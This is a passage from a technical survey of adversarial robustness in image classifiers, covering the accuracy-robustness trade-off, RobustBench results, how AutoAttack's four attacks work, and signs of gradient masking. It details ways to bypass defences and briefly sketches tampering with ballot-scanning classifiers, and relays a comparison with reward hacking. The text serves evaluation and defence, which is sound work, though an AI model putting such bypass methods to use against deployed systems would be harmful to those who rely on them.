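Every distance is more than twice the bound, but only after the team removed a few duplicates and very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

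Yang and colleagues used this separation to derive a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It assigns each image to the nearest class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest gap between classes is about 54 on the scale of 0 to 255. If an attacker changes an image by up to 8, it is still within 8 of its own class and at least 46 away from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The same argument proves that perfect robustness to changes of up to r is possible whenever classes are at least 2r apart.

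Tsipras and colleagues' task doesn't meet this condition. Its features follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so its classes overlap. The theorem also assumes an attacker who can move each weak feature by the full distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

That conclusion depends on what "class" means. In the proof, a class contains every image that could belong to it, whereas a real designer has 5,000 training pictures of cats. A classifier that measures distances only to the training pictures is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new photograph of a cat may well be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any of the cats. Yang and colleagues note this difference and say that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy over the whole distribution. They expect only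 that close pairs are too rare to appear in test sets.

A robust classifier can also be impossible to find even when one exists. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concerns a family of artificial tasks. For every task in the family, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm can always find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. But every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. One feature reveals the label on clean inputs, so clean accuracy is easy to achieve. The robust classifier uses other features, which are too large for the attacker to flip. The rule connecting those features to the label varies between tasks, and an algorithm cannot infer it from a sample.

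Tsipras and colleagues showed that a task can have a built-in trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and Yang and colleagues showed that the standard datasets lack the class overlap that their example depends on. Neither result settles whether anyone can use the available images to train a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

### Too little data, the wrong training or too small a model

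Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difficulty of achieving both clean and robust accuracy lies in generalising from training images to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of the unmodified training images and about 93% of the same images under attack. On test images, it classified 83.51% correctly without an attack and 43.51% under attack.

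They then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. For a TRADES network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. On images of house numbers, another TRADES network gained about 8 points under attack and 2 on clean images. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 85.20%, but accuracy under attack fell slightly. The attack was PGD with only ten steps, so all these accuracies under attack are overestimates. Still, dropout was not designed to counter attacks, yet it sometimes improved both accuracies, which would be hard to explain if the networks were already at an unavoidable limit.

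A shortage of data could cause the same gap. Yang and colleagues cite a linear task, devised by Schmidt and colleagues, in which robustness needs more training examples than clean accuracy does. As Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the task in *Robust Alignment*, each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and under suitable settings one example is enough to reach a fixed clean accuracy. That example points roughly towards the centre of its class, with a small error in every dimension. On clean inputs the errors mostly cancel, but an l-infinity attacker can exploit all of them at once. Wang and colleagues calculate that the number of extra examples needed to close the gap grows with the square root of d, and that these examples need no labels.

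Unlabelled images have helped in practice too. Carmon and colleagues added them to the training data of a 2019 network, which RobustBench lists at 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy. The TRADES network has more layers but reaches only 84.92% and 53.08%. Early defences therefore lost more clean accuracy than they had to.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more data and larger models could go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted the test loss, which combined clean and attacked performance, to the formula

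L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

The team used these fits to choose the sizes of the network and dataset, and trained a network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was still at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. Its training used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, and getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. Scale has improved robustness a lot, but this kind of training will not improve it much further with any feasible amount of computation.

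To find out why the curves stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the object in the label. In 39% of those 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be about 90%, close to the limit of the curves.

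This evidence is thin because it comes from three people who all worked on the project, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. But it complicates the argument from class separation. A change of 8/255 can't turn one CIFAR-10 picture into another from a different class, but it can apparently make a picture look like it belongs to a different class. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct for such an image, while a human viewer may not. A defence with a reported robust accuracy of 95% on this test would exceed the estimate for people.

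### What published defences have paid

Defence papers usually report the clean accuracy of the defended model but not that of a comparable ordinary one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added this figure for 186 models on RobustBench. The table gives average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns compare each defended model with an ordinary model of the same architecture. Where Bunzel found no published figure for that architecture, the fourth column uses a related architecture and the fifth leaves the model out.

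| Dataset and bound | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a related architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates the clean accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary model may also have a better architecture or more pretraining data. Comparing models by architecture gives a closer estimate. The loss is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, and it is smaller under the small l-2 bound, so a single "usual" figure would be misleading. Only two of the 186 models have higher clean accuracy than their matched baselines,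 each by 0.4 points.

Even the matched figures do not come from a controlled experiment. There are only 41 exact matches for CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity bound and 10 for CIFAR-100. The ordinary models' accuracies come from many papers with different training recipes, and some defended models had extra data that their ordinary counterparts lacked. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original training recipes for the ordinary models even where improved ones exist, which probably makes the loss of clean accuracy look smaller.

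Another problem with the averages is that a few unusual entries could distort them. Apart from the ordinary network, RobustBench lists 98 CIFAR-10 entries. Four are defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracy below 1.5% under AutoAttack. Another is a small certified network with only 44.73% clean accuracy. Leaving out either the four failed defences or the certified network would change the average by less than half a point, so the CIFAR-10 result still holds.

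The age of the models matters more. The CIFAR-10 models from 2020 average 84.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2023 average 93.16%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network reaches 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 (a common design with 28 layers). Bunzel gives a clean accuracy of 96.0% for the same design, more than a point higher than RobustBench does. A designer who reports a loss of "less than one point" may therefore have chosen the lower baseline.

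On CIFAR-100, RobustBench's leading entry still has clearly lower clean accuracy than ordinary classifiers. It has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. A smaller ordinary network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 80.75% clean accuracy by Bunzel's figures, and the best ordinary classifier reaches 96.08%.

Combining the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one considerably reduces the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which does this, has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points higher than the leading entry's, and its robust accuracy is less than 1 point lower. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy is 95.19% and its robust accuracy is 69.71%, so it beats the leaderboard's ordinary network on clean images and still resists most attacks. The fairer comparison is with the ordinary network inside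 the mixture, which is much deeper. Even so, a defence with little or no visible loss of clean accuracy can be robust.

Other designers try to improve the training itself. Wang and colleagues studied training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual bound can make it misclassify. Weakening the attack on these fragile images during training hardly changed the network's robustness but changed its clean accuracy. Weakening it on the remaining images greatly reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses a weaker attack on the fragile images. It also adds a consistency rule that the network's output on a blend of two attacked versions of an image should match the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked versions.

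With a small network on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, compared with plain adversarial training. The gains over the best competing method were 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as large as the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, a competing method's clean accuracy was about a point higher. Both accuracies can therefore rise together, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still more than 9 points below the 93.02% that Bunzel reports for an ordinary network of the same small design.

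In October 2026, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) still described the trade-off as persistent in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. They adapted pretrained networks by adversarial training but updated only about 5% of the parameters, those with the largest gradients under attack. On CIFAR-10 with one vision transformer, this gave 3.0 points more clean accuracy and 2.8 points more accuracy under PGD than LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices. This comparison, too, is with another adversarially trained network.

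### How to treat a defence that costs nothing

Clean accuracy alone cannot distinguish a good defence from a broken one. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, while Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, a 2020 defence on the same list, has 93.79% and 0.26%. Rejecting every defence with no visible loss of clean accuracy would also mean rejecting MixedNUTS, and no theorem about real photographs justifies that.

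Unchanged clean accuracy is still a reason to test a defence harder, because ineffective defences can have it too. The ordinary network already has high clean accuracy, so a defence that barely moves its decision boundaries will keep it. Boytsov and colleagues' denoiser kept clean accuracy while the adversarial examples remained. When a defence appears to lose no clean accuracy, a reader can therefore ask which part of the method moves the boundaries away from the images. Adversarial training and TRADES have an explicit loss term for this. A small component added to a finished classifier may have no such term, and then an attack on the whole system is needed to show whether the boundaries moved.

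MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, shows that a defence can lose little clean accuracy and still lose its robustness gain under an attack adapted to it. Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.08 points and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Bunzel therefore names it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. But RobustBench also records a gradient attack adapted to the added operation, which lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, less than the network had without MeanSparse. The same happened with two other networks. Robust accuracy on another CIFAR-10 network rose from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack, then fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack. On a CIFAR-100 network, it rose from 42.66% to 44.78%, then fell to 42.25%.

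A robustness claim needs more testing the further it exceeds what others have achieved. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 94% clean accuracy with 65% robust accuracy would be unremarkable today. The same clean accuracy with 85% robust accuracy would beat the best entry on RobustBench by 11 points, and the first explanation to rule out would be that the attack had failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

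## Running the standard attack suite

Attacks often miss adversarial examples for reasons such as a badly chosen step size or an unsuitable loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a suite, AutoAttack, that avoids many of these failures and runs with the same settings on every model. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack is still the usual choice, and Bunzel describes RobustBench, which relies on it, as the most widely used standardised benchmark of robustness.

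### Gradient attacks that adjust their own steps

The first two attacks are versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, but no single size suits every model. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of twice the bound ε, long enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and shortens them when progress slows. Each step also adds a quarter of the previous movement, which smooths the path.

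In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the previous check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. The run therefore explores widely at first and later refines what it found.

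The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also make PGD fail. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which class comes first, so the classifier's predictions and adversarial examples stay the same, but the gradient of the loss may vanish. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 84%, while logits of 300, 100 and 0 give it a probability that differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

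One of the two APGD attacks keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which in its basic form is

DLR = − (z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the first class is correct, the loss is −2/3 for logits of 3, 1 and 0, and also for 300, 100 and 0. It becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

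The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% across 43 models, and APGD lowered this only to 54.00%. Switching APGD to the basic DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

### An attack on the boundary and a random search

The third attack is FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed it to find the smallest change that alters the prediction, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed bound. At each step, FAB treats the classifier as linear near the current image, so the decision boundary between the correct class c and another class l becomes a flat surface. The distance to that surface is

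|z_l − z_c| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_c‖,

the gap between the two logits divided by the size of the gap's gradient. The attack moves to the surface and slightly beyond, while keeping close to the original image. When it reaches an image that the model misclassifies, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and searches for a closer one.

FAB has no step size to choose. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change its path, because the gap between logits and the gradient of that gap grow by the same factor. Croce and Hein concluded from these two properties that FAB is robust to gradient masking, but it still depends on gradients that point towards the boundary.

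The fourth attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), needs no gradients. It uses random search and looks only at the scores that the model returns. The l-infinity version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each stripe's colour values by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, pushes each colour channel inside it up or down to the limit, and queries the model. It keeps the new square only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image, during which the squares on a CIFAR-10 image shrink from 29 pixels a side to 4.

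AutoAttack runs the four attacks in order and passes on only the images that the model still classifies correctly. An image therefore counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Croce and Hein call the suite parameter-free because they fixed all its settings, including the number of steps, targets and queries. Fixed settings help because designers who test their own defences have little incentive to tune an attack until it succeeds. But designers also know the test in advance, so they can adapt a defence to it, even unintentionally.

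### What the re-test of published defences found

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and nine randomised ones from recent papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The remaining model's designers had tested it with PGD, using 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their published figure.

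No single attack was reliable. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent for four of the models, at an l-infinity bound of 8/255 or 0.031. Level-set training, by Atzmon and colleagues, controls where a network's decision boundaries lie. K-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues, passes on only the largest activations in a layer.

| Model | Clean | Reported robust | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
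|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Level-set training | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| K-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

APGD with cross-entropy barely affected the level-set network, whose gradients were almost all zero until Croce and Hein rescaled the logits. FAB did not fool k-winners-take-all on any image. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best individual attack on any deterministic model, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

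AutoAttack's combined result for k-winners-take-all was far below the claimed 52.4%, but still too high. The defence's output jumps as activations switch on and off, so its gradients are a poor guide for attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Randomised models and the rules of the leaderboard

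A randomised model can give different answers to the same image, so Croce and Hein changed the suite for such models. They made APGD average the gradient over 20 random draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). They dropped FAB because it returns images so close to the boundary that a small random variation can undo the attack. They also made Square Attack average 20 answers before deciding whether to keep a square. All nine randomised entries scored below their published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

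The software package's version for randomised models runs only APGD with averaged gradients, as Boytsov and colleagues point out. When the package detects randomness, it shows a warning that is easy to miss and suggests this version. A user who follows that advice loses random search, the one attack that works without gradients. Habibi and colleagues' 76.63% for their oscillator network comes from the version for randomised models, so on its own the figure doesn't show how well the network would resist random search.

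RobustBench avoids the problem by not accepting randomised models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set three conditions:

- The model's gradients with respect to the input must in general not be zero. A defence that rounds pixel values to a few levels breaks this rule, because a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output.
- The model must give the same output whenever it receives the same image. Otherwise even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and gradient estimates become noisy.
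- The model must not solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering, because computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impractical.

They argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. The rules exclude many purification methods because they add random noise or run an optimisation for each image. A defence may be missing from the leaderboard only because it has to be tested by other means, so its absence is no evidence that it fails.

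Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained model, although the leaderboard can temporarily list an unverified result. The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself and publishes a lower figure if anyone finds a stronger attack. After the k-winners-take-all case, the team also added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient attacks, so it should rarely find adversarial examples that they miss.

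### A model that resists gradient attacks and has no robustness

Boytsov and colleagues' model satisfies all three rules. It attaches a denoising front end to an ordinary classifier with frozen parameters. The front end is a convolutional network called DnCNN, with a skip connection that carries its input directly to its output, so its layers only have to compute a correction to the image. Every operation is differentiable, and engineers commonly use skip connections to help gradients pass through a network, so nothing in this design obviously blocks an attack.

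They trained the front end with the standard adversarial training objective, at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. Robust CIFAR-10 networks normally need dozens of passes over the data, but this front end had at most one. The recipe produced the same effect every time, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several kinds of classifier.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for the CIFAR-10 models based on ResNet-18, a small standard network. The bound is 8/255. Each result comes from a random sample of 500 test images, with a 99% confidence interval where one could be computed. The last two columns are for sets of three models that answer at random.

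| Attack | One plain model | One model with front end | Three plain models | Three models with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 ± 3 | 91 ± 3 | 92 ± 3 | 91 ± 4 |
| PGD, 50 steps and five restarts | 0 | 88 ± 4 | 2 ± 2 | 89 ± 4 |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | not run | 75 ± 5 | not run | 70 ± 6 (followed by Square) |
| Square Attack alone | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 1 | 76 ± 5 | 74 ± 5 |
| PGD that ignores the front end's gradient | not needed | 0 | not needed | 3 ± 2 |

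For the single model, the front end raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88% without reducing clean accuracy. Accuracy was still 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including FAB, but Square Attack reduced it to 1%, the same as without the front end. If a paper reported only the clean and gradient-attack figures, the defence would appear better than any on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

The attack in the last row queried the whole model but ignored the front end's gradient, using the gradient of the bare classifier at each step. This is a simple form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces an unhelpful gradient with one from a substitute. With only 10 steps and five restarts, it made the model misclassify all 500 images. Given the sample size, this result is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 1% under this attack.

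The bypass works because the front end barely changes the image. If f is the front end and h is the classifier, then f(x) ≈ x, so h(f(x)) ≈ h(x). An image that fools the classifier will therefore usually fool the whole model.

A component with almost no effect on the image can ruin the gradient, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. For example, g(t) = t + 0.001 sin(5,000t) never differs from t by more than 0.001, yet its slope ranges from −4 to 6, so at many points it has the wrong sign. An attacker who follows the slope of g gets stuck at a local optimum, but can move steadily in the right direction by treating g(t) as t.

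Boytsov and colleagues did not establish that such ripples are the cause, but their measurements fit that explanation. They measured gradients during attacks on a deeper network, ResNet-152, with and without a front end. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were small, but the most extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger with the front end. Checking for zero or missing gradients would not have revealed the problem.

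### How a random choice defeats the remaining attack

Square Attack exposed the single model's weakness, so the full suite would have caught it. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models and picked one at random for each query. Accuracy was 74% under Square Attack and 70% under the APGD attacks with averaged gradients followed by Square Attack, but 3% under the bypass.

Square Attack works poorly here because it keeps a change only if the score improves on the best so far. Suppose that, for one image, the correct class leads by 2 in the first model, 5 in the second and 8 in the third. A query goes to the first model, and the attack records a best lead of 2. The next square lowers the lead by 0.5 in all three models, but if that query goes to the second or third model, the attack measures a lead of 4.5 or 7.5 and discards a useful change. Early in the search, the attack can make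 the opposite error and keep a square that raises the lead, because the query went to a model with a smaller lead. The search also stops at the first misclassification, even if the other two models still classify the image correctly.

The three plain models show that this effect does not depend on the front end. Their accuracy was 76% under Square Attack but only 2% under ordinary PGD. Random choice weakened the black-box attack, and the front ends weakened the gradient attacks. Only the combination kept accuracy up under both kinds of attack, but it did not make the models robust.

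PGD succeeded against the plain models partly because all three had the same architecture, so one adversarial example could fool them all. To test whether AutoAttack works on more varied models, Boytsov and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-152, a WideResNet and a vision transformer with a bound of 8/255, and picked among them at random. The set kept 64% (± 6) accuracy under PGD, well above the average of 52% (± 3) when the three models were attacked separately. AutoAttack lowered the set's accuracy to 47% (± 6). Averaging gradients over random draws therefore works when the gradients are informative.

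The most misleading result came from classifiers that already had some robustness. Boytsov and colleagues adversarially trained the classifiers with a small bound of 2/255, added front ends, and again chose at random among three models. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy was 94.4%. Accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack, with a bound of 8/255, was still 90.8% (± 2.5), about 17 points above the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's list. When they ran APGD on the classifiers without their front ends and gave the resulting images to the complete model, accuracy fell to 18.2% (± 3.6).

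Boytsov and colleagues describe these last two intervals as 99% intervals, but their widths match 95% intervals for 500 images. At 99%, they would be about ±3.3 and ±4.4, a change too small to matter for a gap of more than 70 points. The 18.2% is an upper bound.

Such randomness can be accidental. In PyTorch, a common neural network library, a model left in training mode may keep switching off random units each time it makes a prediction. Its designers could then run the standard suite without realising that the model is randomised.

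### How much a pass is worth

AutoAttack's figures are most credible for deterministic networks with ordinary adversarial training. The three leading CIFAR-10 entries in Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' paper lost at most 0.06 points when their designers added a further attack. That attack also used gradients, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. But the loss is tiny compared with the failures above, and an error of a few points is more likely than a collapse to zero for a network of this kind.

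The results of each attack are more informative than the final figure. *Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, ran the suite in stages on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained networks, adding FAB and Square Attack to the two APGD attacks made the test about four times as long and lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On a fourth network, whose gradients were misleading, Square Attack lowered it by about 10 more points, from 24.4% to 13.5% in one run. A designer who drops Square Attack to save time may therefore miss the failure of an unsound defence, though the result for a sound one would change little.

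Even the complete suite can fail on a deterministic model with usable gradients. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied defences that add a spare output for every class, so a CIFAR-10 model has 20 outputs. Training steers adversarial pictures of cats towards the spare cat output, and the final answer is "cat" whenever either of the two cat outputs is highest. Such a defence breaks none of RobustBench's three rules. But AutoAttack searches for a change that puts the correct output below some other output, and the easiest way to do that is to raise the spare output for the same class, which leaves the final answer unchanged.

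Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both outputs for the correct class, with most weight on whichever is higher. Against one leading defence, the new attack left 29.52% robust accuracy at a bound of 8/255, where AutoAttack had left 58.61%. The 58.61% looked plausible beside other leaderboard entries, and only someone who knew about the spare outputs could have guessed where to look for the adversarial examples AutoAttack had missed.

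## Signs that an attack failed for the wrong reason

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack's search was faulty, and a results table doesn't show which. A faulty search often leaves signs in the gradients, in how different attacks compare, or in how accuracy changes as the perturbation bound grows. Evaluators can check for these signs before designing a new attack, and readers can sometimes find them in figures that a paper already reports.

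### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence's design can make gradients useless while adversarial examples remain.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. For example, a defence that rounds pixel values to a few levels has zero gradients, although an attacker can still push a value from one level to the next. Rounding errors in the computation can also shatter gradients, as can smooth operations whose gradients don't help the attack, which may be what happened with Boytsov and colleagues' front end.

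Defences that make random choices at each use produce stochastic gradients, each of which describes only one draw. Suppose that raising a pixel value increases the average loss with a slope of 0.1, but the random choices add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each measured slope. A single measurement then has the right sign only 54% of the time, while the average of 100 measurements has the right sign 84% of the time.

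Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient is multiplied by a factor on each pass. Over 100 passes, a gradient that shrinks by a fifth each time falls to about two ten-billionths of its original size, while one that grows by a fifth each time becomes about 80 million times larger. An exploded gradient may be correct at the image itself but completely different a tiny distance away, so following it for a step of normal size doesn't help the attack.

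A network can also learn gradient masking without any such component. In one-step adversarial training, the standard example, the network can reduce its training loss by making the attack fail, which is easier than moving its decision boundaries away from the images. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, relays a comparison with reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A defence may therefore depend on gradient masking even if its designers tried to avoid it.

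### When the loss gradient rounds to zero

A gradient can also shatter in a model with no defence at all. Take a classifier with two classes and logits of 200 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the two logits is

(p₁ − 1, p₂), with p₂ = 1 / (1 + e²⁰⁰) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ and p₁ = 1 − p₂.

The smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores p₂ as 0. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds p₁ to exactly 1. Both entries of the gradient are then 0, so the input gradient is 0 too and PGD never changes the image.

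The first entry is lost when the gap between the logits exceeds about 17, because p₁ then rounds to 1. The second entry remains until the gap reaches about 103. Although it becomes extremely small, it can still guide PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs, as long as later multiplications don't round it to zero. PGD may therefore break a moderately overconfident model while a slightly more confident one appears perfectly robust.

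Dividing both logits by 100 reduces the gap to 2 without changing any of the model's answers. p₂ is then about 0.12 and the gradient is (−0.12, 0.12), which PGD can follow. The attacker can also use the difference between the two logits as the loss, which has a gradient of (−1, 1) whatever the gap.

Gradients can be zero even in models that nobody has tried to defend. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that the models classified correctly. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000 images. A simpler convolutional network had zero gradients for all the filled bubbles but none of the empty ones, and a linear classifier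 had no zero gradients.

The task is easy enough that training can drive the logits far apart, and the ResNet-20's average confidence was exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for the other. When the training data included ambiguous marks, the number of bubbles for which it had zero gradients fell to 23 filled and 156 empty. The simpler network still had zero gradients for 498 filled bubbles, so harder data did not reliably fix the problem. Mahmood and colleagues knew of no earlier case of gradient masking in a model without a defence.

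AutoAttack's DLR loss needs a third logit, so the researchers repaired the attack by adapting the loss for two classes. Even a high robust accuracy may be worth little in their setting, where models read marks on ballots. In one example, the leading candidate is two points ahead and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. Someone who tampers with the printing of the ballots can reverse the result if only 10% of the altered empty bubbles register as votes and three in ten voters whose ballots then show two votes submit them anyway. The researchers did not test any real tabulator's software, and printing and scanning removed much of the attack's effect.

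### Five signs in the results

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a gradient attack is working properly.

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. The longer attack has every opportunity that the shorter one has, so it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker knows, so the additional information, which is mainly the gradient, must be leading the search astray.
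- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the picture entirely, so the fault has to lie with the attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points inside the perturbation set. A directed search should do better than a blind one.
- A larger bound does not make the attack more successful. The larger perturbation set contains the whole of the smaller one, so every earlier success is still available, and a much larger set should offer many more.

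They warn that these signs may not cover every case of gradient masking. Gomes tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks, and the results include some clear examples and some failures that the signs barely reveal. The table shows accuracies in per cent for five of them. The black-box attack estimates gradients from queries. The bound is 8/255 unless the column heading gives another.

| Network | Clean | One step | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no bound | Black-box | AutoAttack |
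|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained against one-step attacks of 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

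Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

The network trained against PGD shows none of the signs. The network trained against one-step attacks was more accurate under a one-step attack than on clean images, and its accuracy under that attack rose further, to 88.5%, when the bound doubled, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

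Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, shows two signs that PGD failed for the wrong reason. PGD still failed on 4% of the images with no bound on the perturbation, and doubling the bound lowered accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 points, compared with 21.5 for the network trained against PGD. AutoAttack then found adversarial examples for another third of the images.

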